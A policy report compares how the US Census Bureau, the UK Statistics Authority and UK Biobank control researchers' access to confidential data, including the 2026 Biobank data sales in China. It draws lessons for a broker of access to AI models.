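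The bureau has milder sanctions for researchers who skip the review but release only results that it would have approved. For a first offence, it suspends their access and sends a warning letter, usually with a copy to their head of department or dean. For a second, it bans them from new projects for a year and normally writes to the university's president. After a third, they can never apply again. If the release did break the confidentiality rules, the bureau immediately suspends the researcher's sworn status and may refer the case for prosecution.

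The host also risks losing its centre, because the bureau can close one temporarily or permanently after two or more breaches within 12 months. Closure would cut off everyone who works there, which gives universities and colleagues a reason to watch for carelessness. Penalties on individuals do not give them that reason. A model broker could write most of these sanctions into its contracts, including the one on the host, but only a legislature could make every wrongful disclosure a crime.

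### Research that must benefit the bureau

Section 23(c) lets the bureau swear in outsiders only to assist with its own work. The bureau therefore requires every project on its confidential data to benefit its programmes in at least one of 13 ways. A project might test the quality of a survey, link two datasets, improve how the bureau handles missing answers, or produce new estimates about the population. Projects that use tax data must offer at least two benefits from a shorter list of nine, and the IRS must agree that helping the bureau is their main purpose.

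Other agencies' data do not come with the same condition, according to the Michigan RDC's *Benefits to the U.S. Census Bureau*, although some have had benefit rules of their own. The slides from Georgetown FSRDC compare the bureau with NCHS and another health agency, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), as they stood in 2019:

| | Census Bureau | NCHS | AHRQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the agency | Required and weighted heavily | Not required | Not required |
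| Approval rate | 70% | Nearly 100% | 90–100% |
| Typical wait for a decision | 4 to 6 months | 8 to 10 weeks | 3 to 6 months |

The bureau's lower approval rate is consistent with the suspicion that the rule keeps out worthwhile research, but the table can't prove it, because Census proposals were broader, ran to as many as 30 pages, and may have had more problems with feasibility or confidentiality. The rates also leave out researchers who gave up after an administrator's first response.

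The bureau's main defence is that it has no legal power to admit people who will not assist it. It tells researchers that nobody has a right to sworn status, and describes their work as a "joint venture" in which outside experts produce estimates that complement its own publications. This description has some basis. In one example in the guidelines, researchers compared outside records of company mergers with the bureau's register of businesses and reported the mismatches to its staff. The Census Bureau's *Management Team* also lists a "knowledge transfer officer", who passes such findings to the people who run its programmes.

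In practice the rule probably excludes few subjects. Most proposals rely on the benefit of describing the population, which almost any competent statistical study can provide. The second benefit for tax data commonly comes from examining the data themselves, so the economist studying imports could keep the topic and add a report on errors in port records. The burden is mainly time, especially for newcomers who do not know the bureau's data or what its staff would find useful.

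Other restrictions are more likely to affect what people study. The Census Bureau expects proposals to make no specific policy recommendations and bans data that could reveal an individual's party affiliation. It also warns in its *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2024) that it "may not approve proposals that examine sensitive topics or populations". The bureau does not define "sensitive" there but tells researchers to ask their administrator early, so an administrator could discourage a project before anyone formally refuses it. This wording predates the current administration.

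Researchers may also come across something they did not propose to study. The bureau will not release results outside a project's approved scope, and it rarely lets a team widen the scope. These limits protect confidentiality and stop people from browsing the data, but a researcher who finds an embarrassing pattern may need the bureau's permission to pursue it.

AI developers would have no such law to cite, but they might still ask for research that benefits them. A study of how to make a model refuse dangerous requests would pass easily, but one that showed the model harming customers might not. If a broker accepted a benefit rule at all, it would need criteria as broad as the bureau's and the power to apply them itself. It would also need to publish its reasons when it refused a project as sensitive, which the bureau does not promise to do in its guidelines.

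### Who gets in and what they study

Outside researchers had worked on more than 600 projects with restricted Census data by April 2025, according to the Census Bureau. If that total goes back to 1994, it averages about 20 new projects a year. The bureau publishes each project's title, abstract, researchers and datasets. A broker of access to AI models could easily do the same, which would let outsiders see which kinds of research it had approved.

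Economic questions have been prominent in the centres' research. The Census Bureau's *Boston* lists research on innovation, entrepreneurship and wage differences among recent work by more than 150 active local investigators. An early Chicago project examined whether the quality of employers' health insurance varied by location. The network's 2025 research conference drew nearly 120 people and had 33 presentations, according to the Census Bureau's *2025 FSRDC Conference Highlights*. These examples show that the centres produce research, but not how much more the same researchers would have produced with easier access.

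Access appears to be uneven. Sarathy and boyd, in *The Gift of Federal Statistics*, call the process "unpredictable, bureaucratic, and inequitable". The American Economic Association describes recent reforms as an attempt to extend use of confidential data beyond "small communities of established users at well-resourced universities". The centres' funding model helps explain the problem, since a rich university can join a consortium and spare its staff the fees, while a researcher at a small college may have to pay them and travel to another city.

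In 2023 America's DataHub, a consortium that commissions work on federal data, asked for a study of people the centres did not serve, including researchers at minority-serving institutions, local governments and non-profit groups. The University of Michigan won the $499,406 award through ICPSR, with partners in Texas and California (America's DataHub, *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, 2023).

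### Fewer staff behind the rooms

The centres depend on agencies that have lost many people since January 2025. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association, found that all 13 principal statistical agencies had shrunk. Four that supply data to the centres each lost about a fifth of their staff:

| Agency | Staff in fiscal 2024 | Staff in fiscal 2026 | Change |
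|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | 473 | 374 | −21% |
| NCHS | 451 | 368 | −18% |

The first three rows count part-time workers as whole employees, and many of the Census Bureau's part-timers are field staff. The bureau's staff fell by 13% when measured in full-time posts. Other agencies lost a much larger share of their staff. The National Center for Education Statistics went from about 100 people to 12.

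Money is a less immediate problem for the bureau. Its total budget for fiscal 2026 rose by 8%, mostly to prepare for the 2030 census, but the part that pays for its regular surveys fell by 3% before adjusting for inflation. Congress has so far rejected most of the much larger cuts the administration requested for the statistical agencies. Seven agencies, including the bureau, have begun hiring again, but new recruits will take years to gain the experience of the staff who left.

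Many senior posts at the Census Bureau were vacant or temporarily filled in July 2026. The bureau had lacked a permanent director since early 2025, and 18 of its 43 divisions and offices had acting heads. It also had no associate director for research and methodology, the official who sends the letter after a researcher's second offence under the breach rules. The centres had two acting co-directors in February 2026 but a permanent director by May. Outside scientists have also lost a formal way to advise the bureau. Its parent, the Commerce Department, ended the bureau's scientific advisory committee and two others in June 2025, according to The Census Project's *June 2025 Census Project Update* (2025).

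It is harder to say how much this has slowed research at the centres. In SSRS's *EMERGE Public Data User Survey Report* (2026), 54% of the federal data users surveyed said recent changes had a major effect on their work, and another 39% reported a minor effect. Respondents mentioned delayed data and less technical help. But the survey covered users of federal statistics in general, most of whom never need a secure room. Comparing approval and release times before and after 2025 would be a better test, and the bureau could publish those times without revealing anything confidential.

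A new policy may affect what researchers can publish. In early June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding "noise" (small random changes) to their numbers to protect confidentiality. The agencies may still merge categories or withhold figures. Pierson and colleagues argue that the order seems to undermine the agencies' legal authority to choose their own methods.

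The bureau's handbook, which predates the order by four months, says that estimates for areas with fewer people than the least populous state often need added noise before release. If the order covers this work, a researcher studying a few small counties may now have to combine them with others or leave the results out. The order may not apply, because the bureau does not treat researchers' papers as official data products. Even so, a department that neither owns a centre nor reviews its proposals can change which results are released from it. The hosts pay for the rooms and have seats on the executive committee, but this gives them no power to overrule the department.

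## Accrediting researchers by statute in the UK and the US

The US Census Bureau decides which researchers may use the data it holds. In the UK, part of that decision is made independently. A 2017 law gave public bodies a general power to share their records for research, and the UK Statistics Authority, an independent public body, vets the researchers and their projects. In 2018 the US Congress required all statistical agencies to use one application process but left the decision with each agency. Neither law gives researchers a right to the data.

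### What the British Act permits

Chapter 5 of Part 5 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* allows but does not require a public authority to disclose information it holds to someone doing research. If the information concerns particular people, it must first be stripped of their identities and processed so that they are unlikely to be identified by deduction. The same rule protects companies, which the Act counts as persons. The power does not cover information that authorities hold in connection with health services or adult social care, so a study of schooling and illness would need another legal route to the medical records.

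A disclosure that meets the Act's conditions does not breach a duty of confidence or most other legal restrictions, so officials cannot cite these as reasons not to share. Data protection law still applies, though, and officials can refuse for other reasons. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions* describes research use as "always at the data owner's discretion". HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, reads the law the same way. Its staff manual, *IDG55450*, calls the legislation "permissive" and adds that HMRC must consider the cost. Since the Act lets public bodies charge researchers the full cost of the work, cost should rarely justify a refusal unless the department has no staff to spare.

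### Researchers, projects and secure environments

The UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers, projects and trusted research environments separately under its *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018). Researchers need a degree with a significant amount of mathematics or statistics, or three years' experience of quantitative research. They must also complete any training the Authority requires, sign a declaration and agree to appear on a public register. The usual course, Safe Researcher Training, covers how to handle data and prepare results for release, and ends with a test. People still gaining the necessary skills can work under an accredited researcher's supervision.

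A project must be lawful, ethical and in the public interest. It may not use more data than it needs, and the team must publish its results. The criteria list several purposes that count as being in the public interest, such as challenging existing research, including official statistics. A researcher who wants to show that a government figure is wrong can therefore cite a published rule that allows it.

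Trusted research environments must show that they have secure systems, trained staff and suitable policies, and must accept audits. Accreditation lasts up to five years for environments, researchers and projects. By mid-2026 the UK Statistics Authority had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, 12 environments and nearly 1,300 projects, according to its consultation on new criteria, *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026).

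A researcher who knowingly or recklessly discloses information that identifies someone faces up to two years in prison, compared with up to five for wrongfully disclosing American census data. The Act makes exceptions for whistleblowing and for journalism in the public interest, but not if the information came from HMRC. In HMRC cases, prosecutors also don't have to prove that the researcher knew the disclosure was wrong, although reasonably believing it was lawful is a defence.

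The Authority can also withdraw accreditation. Most of the grounds are specific, such as breaking an agreement with the data owner or failing to complete training. But bringing the scheme "into disrepute" is a much vaguer ground, and in theory the Authority could use it against someone whose criticism had embarrassed a department.

A Research Accreditation Panel oversees the scheme. Its terms of reference, in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), provide for an independent chair, at least six other independent members, at least three representatives of government data providers, and a representative of the National Statistician. Members with a conflict of interest should withdraw from a decision where appropriate. Even so, data owners can outnumber outsiders. Six of the ten members who attended the meeting on 15 May 2025 worked for governments or agencies that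 hold data.

Applicants can appeal only on the ground that the panel broke its procedures or there was some other serious irregularity. They can't appeal just because the panel misjudged a project's public benefit. The panel's own chair normally helps decide the appeal, alongside an independent member and the chair of an ethics committee, and their decision is final.

### One application process for sixteen American agencies

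The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) requires other federal agencies to supply data to a statistical agency that asks for them, as far as practicable and unless another law forbids it. This requirement can enlarge the collections that researchers apply to use, but researchers cannot invoke it themselves.

The Act requires a Standard Application Process for researchers, with one form, common criteria, deadlines, an appeals process and public reporting. Sixteen statistical agencies and units must take part. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the detailed rules, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) manages the online portal, which opened in December 2022.

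NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) shows that agencies took an average of 53 days in 2025 to decide on an application for one agency's data, against a limit of 84. Applications involving several agencies took an average of 129 days, against a limit of 168. Some applications missed the deadline because four agencies had paused their reviews, postponed their application window or withdrawn datasets from the catalogue.

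Researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025, about 27% fewer than the average for the previous two years. Pauses at some agencies explain at least part of the fall. The statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service, for example, normally accepts applications only in June, but it postponed that window in 2025. A freeze on personnel work also kept it from bringing in researchers whose projects it had approved in 2024. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) stopped reviewing applications in March for lack of staff.

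The Bureau of Labor Statistics went further and in July suspended access to all its restricted datasets except six from a long-running survey of young people. Those six attract about 80% of applications for the bureau's restricted data, so most future applicants could still apply. But the bureau also cancelled approved projects already under way on the suspended data, apart from some on fatal injuries at work, which it allowed to continue until June 2026.

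OMB responded by asking the agencies for regular updates and having NCSES warn applicants. When an agency breaks the rules, OMB's policy is to work with it until it complies. This may be the only practical response to a staff shortage, but it makes the deadlines depend on budgets that the Evidence Act does not guarantee.

NCSES publishes a combined approval rate, and the portal gives rates for each agency, but the annual report leaves out applications that researchers withdrew or that lapsed after six months of inactivity. A broker of access to AI models that wanted to show it was neutral would also have to count these applications and ask the applicants why they didn't continue.

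ICPSR built and ran the portal, but in September 2025 NCSES awarded the contract to Mathematica, a research company, after a competition. Mathematica was to launch a new portal on a government web address in 2026, with ICPSR running the old one until then. The change did not affect who approved applications, because the agencies had always done that themselves. A broker of access to AI models could likewise hire a contractor to handle its forms without giving the contractor any power over access.

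### One economist in each country

Suppose an economist wants to know how school results affect earnings at age 30. In Britain she could use the Longitudinal Education Outcomes dataset, which links school records with later employment, benefits and pay. She would take the training and become accredited, then apply through the trusted research environment where she planned to work. Staff there would help with the form. The departments that own the records would have to agree to her project, normally before it reached the panel.

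The panel's review would then be quick. The average review fell from 19 working days in 2021 to 1.75 in 2025, according to *Research Accreditation Panel*, a UK Statistics Authority article on the panel's first five years by its chair, Paul Boyle. The panel's staff now accredit simple projects themselves, in 0.63 days on average, while panel members take 3.1 days on harder ones.

Boyle acknowledges that this is only one part of the process. *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) reports that many researchers believed getting access took more than 12 months. They may have been wrong, since they often did not understand the stages or know how long each one took, but the environments could settle the question by publishing how long access takes. ADR UK's *Working with researchers* says the wait is weeks or months, depending partly on the number of data owners.

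In the United States the economist would search a catalogue of 1,564 datasets and fill in the common form. A federal agency would have to answer within 84 days if she needed only its data, but the deadline would not apply if she also needed a state's school records, because the state is outside the process. From the portal's launch to the end of 2025, applications that needed outside approval took 196 days on average. Nobody would have reviewed her application if she had asked NCES for data in the summer of 2025.

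After approval, a researcher would still have to pass the security checks of the agency that owns the data, as The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* explains. Agencies have been looking for ways to recognise each other's checks and training, but for now the researcher might have to repeat some of them for a second agency.

A researcher's British accreditation carries over to her next project, but the project needs its own approval. Even a small change can require a new application. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Case Study E*, a policy researcher has to reapply to run the same analysis on an updated version of the same data. British research environments began testing a shared application form in late 2025, which should at least spare applicants from learning a new one each time.

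| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The data owner, and the Authority or its panel | Each agency whose data the project needs |
| Time in 2025 | 1.75 working days for project accreditation; the owner has no deadline | 53 days for one agency, 129 for several |
| Grounds for refusal | Published criteria for accreditation; the owner's discretion | Common criteria and each agency's own law |
| Appeal | Only over the panel's procedure | The Act requires an appeals process |
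| What carries over | The researcher's accreditation, for up to five years | The form, but not always the security checks |

### Does a published test make access more neutral?

Published criteria should help critics get access on the same terms as other users, because refused researchers can check the decision against the rules and outsiders can see in the register which projects were approved. The British rule that allows research to challenge official statistics is especially useful, because an owner with full discretion could reject such a project without mentioning its subject.

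But the British criteria bind only the accreditors, not the owners of the data. In May 2025 the panel considered a project on business growth presented by officials from the Office for National Statistics and the business department. HMRC had not yet agreed to supply its data. The Authority's head of legal services advised that the criteria did not require the owner's prior approval and that a lack of approval should not block an otherwise suitable project. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025), members nonetheless accredited only an exploratory version without HMRC's data, and agreed to meet again once HMRC had approved.

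They also worried that applicants might use accreditation to put pressure on data owners. But owners' decisions are not always sound, and pressure from an independent panel is one of the few ways to make an unreasonable owner reconsider. The panel's terms of June 2026 largely favour the owners. Owners should approve a project before the panel accredits it, and only in rare cases will the panel accredit a project subject to the owners' later agreement.

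If a department turns down a project before the panel sees it, the refusal is missing from the panel's record of decisions and can't be appealed through the panel. The Act does not require departments to explain their refusals or decide by a certain date. The panel has promised to publish its reasons for rejecting projects, but these would not include the departments' reasons.

Departments that own data have a motive to avoid critics. *Processes*, part of a 2024 review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, found that the duty to publish results may make departments nervous about negative findings. They also fear, more reasonably, that analysts who misunderstand the data will publish mistakes. The review does not establish that departments have refused researchers because of what they might find. Testing that would require a list of refused projects, with the subject of each and the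 reason for refusal.

Accreditation leaves the data owner's veto in place, and some researchers complain that it adds another layer of approval. The panel's review takes little time, but preparing the application takes more. Researchers told the regulator that they had to describe their statistical methods in detail before they had explored the data. The Authority replied that it needs this information to judge whether a project could serve the public interest. The regulator was not fully persuaded, and asked the Authority to make sure it did not demand more than the law requires.

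Accreditation certifies that an environment is fit to serve researchers, but an accredited environment can refuse new projects. In September 2025 the Integrated Data Service, run by the Office for National Statistics, stopped accepting unsolicited applications for new projects from outside. The panel still renewed its accreditation, partly so that existing collaborations could continue, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025).

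Without a common scheme, getting access to data can take much longer. *The road to hell winds on* describes a project that linked national health data, most of which the Act does not cover. The team needed 39 documents and two and a half years to get the data. To reuse the data for a second study, it had to start again, waiting nearly two years for the first approvals and another 18 months for the data. Linking health records is unusually difficult, so this one case does not show how much time the Act saves elsewhere. It does show that an earlier approval may save little time when nobody has to recognise it.

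The American law is the more useful model because its deadlines and appeals apply to the agencies that hold the data. The British panel answers within days but holds no data. If a law on access to AI models copied only the British system, a developer could still turn away a critic whom the state had accredited. The law could instead combine the two systems by accrediting researchers once for all developers and requiring each developer to answer within a fixed time. The developer would have to give written reasons based on published grounds, and somebody outside the company would have to hear appeals.

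PA Consulting, working with the Office for National Statistics and another public body, interviewed 29 experts and recommended giving the civil servants who run UK government departments a formal mandate to share data, according to Global Government Forum's *Formal data-sharing mandates should be introduced in UK public sector, suggests study* (2025).

The criteria the UK Statistics Authority proposed in July 2026 are more modest. They would reduce the experience that researchers without a suitable degree need from three years to two, and require environments to set and monitor target times for preparing data and checking results. They would also bar access from outside the UK. They set no deadline for data owners, and the Authority could not use them to remove the owners' veto, because the veto comes from the Act.

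## Fees, approvals and disputes over access: UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. It decides for itself which researchers may use the data, and it has offered the data to researchers around the world on the same terms since 2012. In April 2026, sellers advertised some of the data on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone, and seven months later it was still preparing or carrying out a staged reopening.

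### Funders, board and committees

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and lifestyle, gave blood and other samples, and agreed to let researchers follow their health through medical records. They also consented to use by researchers in any country, at universities or companies. The charity has about 300 staff, according to UK Biobank's *The world's most comprehensive biomedical dataset*.

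Five funders have representatives on the board: Wellcome, the Medical Research Council, Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and the National Institute for Health and Care Research. An Access Committee, led by a board member, considers applications. It can refer difficult ones to an Ethics Advisory Committee or to a group of participants. UK Biobank (2026) gives the fullest account of these arrangements in a report published in June, after the sale listings.

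UK Biobank has several large funders, so it depends less on any one of them than the UK Data Service does on the ESRC. But funders want researchers to use what they have paid for, so a board of funders may accept more risk than the volunteers would. In 2019, the Medical Research Council's executive chair and a senior Wellcome official attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use the data.

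The government told the House of Lords that UK Biobank is "operationally independent" (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank*, 2026). But public bodies supply the hospital and other health records that make the collection so useful, and they can withhold them. A research ethics committee must also renew its approval of the whole collection every five years, so individual projects need no separate ethics approval.

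### Approval and fees

A project must be "health-related research that is in the public interest". The research institute has to show a record of health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check that each researcher belongs to a recognised organisation. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford, reviews the applications.

Applicants summarise their plans, choose the data they want and confirm that the project meets the test. medConfidential (2026), which campaigns for medical privacy, complains that the form seems to contain even fewer questions than it did in 2024. A short form suits exploratory research, since people looking for unexpected links between genes and disease cannot say in advance what they will find, but it also gives the committee little information for judging applications.

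Once UK Biobank approves a project, the institution signs a three-year Material Transfer Agreement, whose terms it cannot negotiate. Researchers must publish their findings and send their results back for others to use. The institution reports every year, and UK Biobank compares the project's papers with the approved plan and the list of registered researchers.

At first, each project received only the data it needed to test a particular idea. In 2016–17 the Access Committee began to approve exploratory projects with much broader datasets. This made research easier, but one careless or dishonest user could now expose far more data.

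Fees depend on the kinds of data a project uses. In the early 2020s, three years of access cost £3,000, £6,000 or £9,000, and students and researchers in poorer countries paid £500. Researchers also pay for storage and computing on the platform, less any credits they receive.

These prices cannot have covered the cost of the service. If all of the roughly 3,000 projects running in mid-2024 had paid the highest fee, they would have brought in £9 million a year. Employing 300 staff at £50,000 each would cost £15 million a year, before any spending on computers or laboratories. Wellcome gave £20 million to set up the platform and later paid for computing credits, and the cloud company donated some storage. Fees probably cover well under half of UK Biobank's costs, which keeps the data affordable but means that spending on security competes with spending on research for grant money.

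### Insurers, race science and China

In November 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with companies in the insurance business. Before recruitment began, UK Biobank had told the public that insurers would not get data, even in anonymised form. It replied to the report that participants had consented to health research by companies and that no insurer had received information identifying anyone.

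The reply addresses the fear that an insurer might look up a volunteer and raise their premium, but not the objection that insurers could use the findings to set prices for everyone. A study that predicts who will develop heart disease can be good health research and also help an insurer avoid high-risk customers. The access test covers what a project studies much more than who will profit from it. After the report, 31 participants withdrew.

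BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that in 2024 undercover filming showed a team that promotes racist pseudoscience claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank said it had found no evidence that the group had its participants' records. This is limited reassurance, because researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data by then, and UK Biobank could check its own list of users but not every copy on their computers. But the group may have been boasting, or may have had only the summary results that anyone can download.

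BMJ Group says that intelligence officials raised concerns in 2025 about the number of applications UK Biobank had approved from China, which made up one in five of all successful applications. They presumably worried that a foreign state could obtain the data through its universities. In UK Biobank's defence, the volunteers had agreed to access on equal terms for researchers everywhere, and its staff had consulted the government's security advisers about some types of applicant. Press coverage of the subject led 166 people to withdraw.

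UK Biobank's formal terms are more neutral than those of most archives, because a hospital in Changsha signs the same contract as a university in Leeds. A ban on one country would have ended this equal treatment without stopping careless users elsewhere. But the contract can be harder to enforce abroad, where UK Biobank depends on foreign institutions to investigate their own staff.

### GP records and a condition from the NHS

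Volunteers agreed at the start that researchers could see their medical records, but for most of the next 20 years UK Biobank could not get their family doctor (GP) records for general research. The Times' *Watershed moment as doctors records linked to UK Biobank* (2026) describes a long battle against bureaucracy. GPs see many conditions that never reach a hospital. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports that the records should double the number of known cases of illnesses such as arthritis and dementia.

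In February 2026 the government directed NHS England to collect coded GP records for studies whose participants have given explicit consent. NHS England, rather than each GP practice, would be legally responsible for the data. Critics objected because GPs had supplied records only for Covid-19 research. medConfidential's *The Biobank Direction* (2025) argues that the plan broke a "pandemic-only" promise and put doctors in an impossible position with their patients.

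The volunteers had asked for researchers to have their records, so their consent is a good reason to share them. It is a weaker response to GPs, who had handed over a dataset for one purpose and then learned that the government would use it for another. The government could have avoided some of this dispute by collecting the volunteers' records again.

In 2025 NHS England, UK Biobank and the government agreed that researchers would not see GP records on the platform until there were checks on what they took out. UK Biobank had run the platform without such checks since 2021. Because NHS England could refuse to provide the data, it obtained a safeguard for the GP records that the existing records still lacked.

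### Participants' data in public code

Journals often require researchers to publish the computer code behind their results. Some researchers accidentally included UK Biobank participants' data when they posted their code on public sites such as GitHub. In March 2026 The Guardian reported that this had happened repeatedly. UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices to have files removed, and one file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates.

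The chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), told participants there was no evidence that anybody had been identified against their will in 14 years. UK Biobank pointed to compulsory training, daily automated scans and penalties, and said it had suspended a major American university over one researcher's carelessness.

The dispute is about what "de-identified" means. UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers, and leaves out or blurs details such as rare occupations. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) replies that this only stops people from identifying a stranger's record. Someone who knows that a colleague took part, and when she had two operations, might pick out her record and read the rest of it.

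The Guardian had identified one volunteer, who cooperated. That showed a match was possible with some help, but not how often an outsider could make one. UK Biobank's lack of known cases is also limited evidence, because someone who identified a neighbour would have no reason to report it. Its Oversight Committee accepted that there was little hard evidence on the risk.

The accidents happened partly because the original system let approved researchers download data to their own computers until 2024. About 1,500 institutions did so under their contracts. Around 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects could still lawfully hold downloaded data, some until April 2027. A scan of GitHub can find a file posted publicly, but not one on a laptop or a private server.

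### Three listings on a shopping site

On 14 April 2026 an unnamed researcher, probably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers that mentioned UK Biobank or similar projects. Most offered either results that were already public or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer participants' records.

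The seller behind the first listing advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer and obtained screenshots, which they traced to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate student who was not registered on the project had borrowed a colleague's login, exported the data and offered them for sale.

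In the second case, a screenshot in the listing contained participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher contacted the seller and concluded that the dataset on offer was not his team's. UK Biobank examined a copy and traced it to another project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing codes got into the listing. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner, but said it might reconsider when the investigation ended.

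A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained a sample from the third listing, and staff traced it to Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a temporary employee who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank banned Tongji and Second Xiangya too.

Another tip on 25 April concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches data analysis. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not link the sample dataset it had received to a particular project.

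UK Biobank believes nobody bought data through the three listings, which Alibaba removed quickly. But UK Biobank's own contractor had obtained a dataset, so at least one seller could supply real data. UK Biobank also had to rely on the hospitals' accounts of what their staff had done, which it could not verify. medConfidential (2026) claims that all the main types of data have leaked and that the June report failed to tell participants this. The report does acknowledge that many copies remain outside UK Biobank's control, but it does not estimate how many have reached people who should not have them.

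UK Biobank told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, about the breach within three days. It took six days to tell the government and a week to tell its full board. On 23 April it closed the platform at the government's request, shortly before a minister announced the breach in Parliament. Staff then contacted about 425,000 participants by email and post. This took until 7 May, so many participants first heard the news from the media.

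By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed that they were withdrawing, about one in every 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. Another 109 were undecided or had yet to reply. Some volunteers may have lost confidence but still wanted their data to help medicine, so the low number of withdrawals doesn't prove that everyone else was content.

### How the records left the platform

In 2024 UK Biobank tried to solve the problem of uncontrolled copies of its data by requiring researchers to work on its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud system hosted in Britain. With a few exemptions, new projects could no longer download participants' data. The platform marked every file UK Biobank supplied as non-downloadable.

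Researchers still needed to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had made. It could not distinguish a table of results from a table of data on individual participants. A user could open a protected file, change it slightly and save it as a new one, which the platform would treat as the user's own work. The rules forbade this and the compulsory training covered it, but nobody checked files before users downloaded them.

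The approval process did not prevent the data from being taken, because it dealt with the project and its institution. UK Biobank had approved the projects at Second Xiangya and Tongji, checked the registered researchers and obtained signed contracts. According to the hospitals, the people who took the data were not among those researchers. A login shows only that someone has the right password, and a researcher can share a password with a colleague, along with any security code sent to their phone.

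UK Biobank had described its system in terms of the Five Safes. By its own summary, it relied on contracts to provide a safe setting and on reviews of publications to ensure safe outputs. A publication review comes months after the data have left and covers only what researchers choose to publish. The Five Safes allow a strong control to make up for a weak one, but both of these controls depended on the honesty of the same researchers.

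UK Biobank's information security certificate, BSI's *Certificate of Registration*, covered how it managed its systems but did not establish that anyone checked researchers' exports. In a 2025 audit, NHS England found that UK Biobank's documents left out the duty to report any security incident to NHS England immediately. The platform's operator looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank's internet searches did not find the listings, and it learned of them from a stranger's email.

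### Nine recommendations

The board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate the breach. All five members already sat on UK Biobank committees, and one chaired the Access Committee, whose procedures were in question. The Oversight Committee's secretary was the charity's general counsel, who was also one of the executives it interviewed. An outside risk expert took part, but the inquiry was less independent than such a serious breach called for. Its findings were still quite critical, and the board accepted all nine recommendations.

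| Subject | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours |
| Participants | Be ready to email or write to all of them on the same day |
| Systems | Commission an outside review of security |
| Access | Review the whole process, including penalties for researchers |
| Monitoring | Create a security team that looks for misuse |
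| Existing downloads | Get researchers to delete their copies, and audit the riskiest cases |
| New downloads | Check everything that leaves the platform, by hand at first and later by machine |
| Re-identification | Commission research on the risk, including the risk from new AI models |
| Appetite for risk | Decide again how much risk the board will accept |

None of the nine deals directly with borrowed logins, although the review of access could. The committee said that once output checking was in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". This is too confident, because the Second Xiangya project had downloaded data in earlier years, and output checking on the platform does not affect copies already held elsewhere. An unregistered person could also borrow a login and look at the data on screen.

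The recommendation on existing downloads may be the hardest to carry out. UK Biobank already had the right to audit institutions, but an auditor who finds no data on a university's server can't rule out that a former student kept a copy.

AI adds another difficulty, because a researcher who trains a model on participants' records may want to export the model as one of their results. The committee warned that someone could then prompt it to reproduce some of the records. A person checking exports would see a file of numbers, with no names or diagnoses, and would need special tests to find out what the model had memorised.

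### What has happened since June

On 2 July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out how organisations should make such data available to approved users. It draws on the Five Safes, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank planned to readmit researchers in stages from September. Collins (2026) told them in *UKB-RAP* that they could not download any results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027.

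UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists the conditions for restoring access. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied. Each institution also had to complete its training and annual reports and confirm that it had deleted data from finished projects. This last condition gives UK Biobank more leverage over old downloads than letters did, because failing to confirm deletion for one project can now keep a whole university out, but it won't work on institutions that no longer want access.

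The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had found the platform met its requirements, but he was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). On 26 November the University of Manchester invited users to hear about the "staged reopening" (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026). Some researchers may therefore have regained access by early December, or been about to.

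Other work will take longer to recover. UK Biobank stopped accepting applications for new projects and hoped to start again in late 2026. It does not expect to release new data until the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). It will extend existing projects and computing credits by six months, which is less time than many users have already lost.

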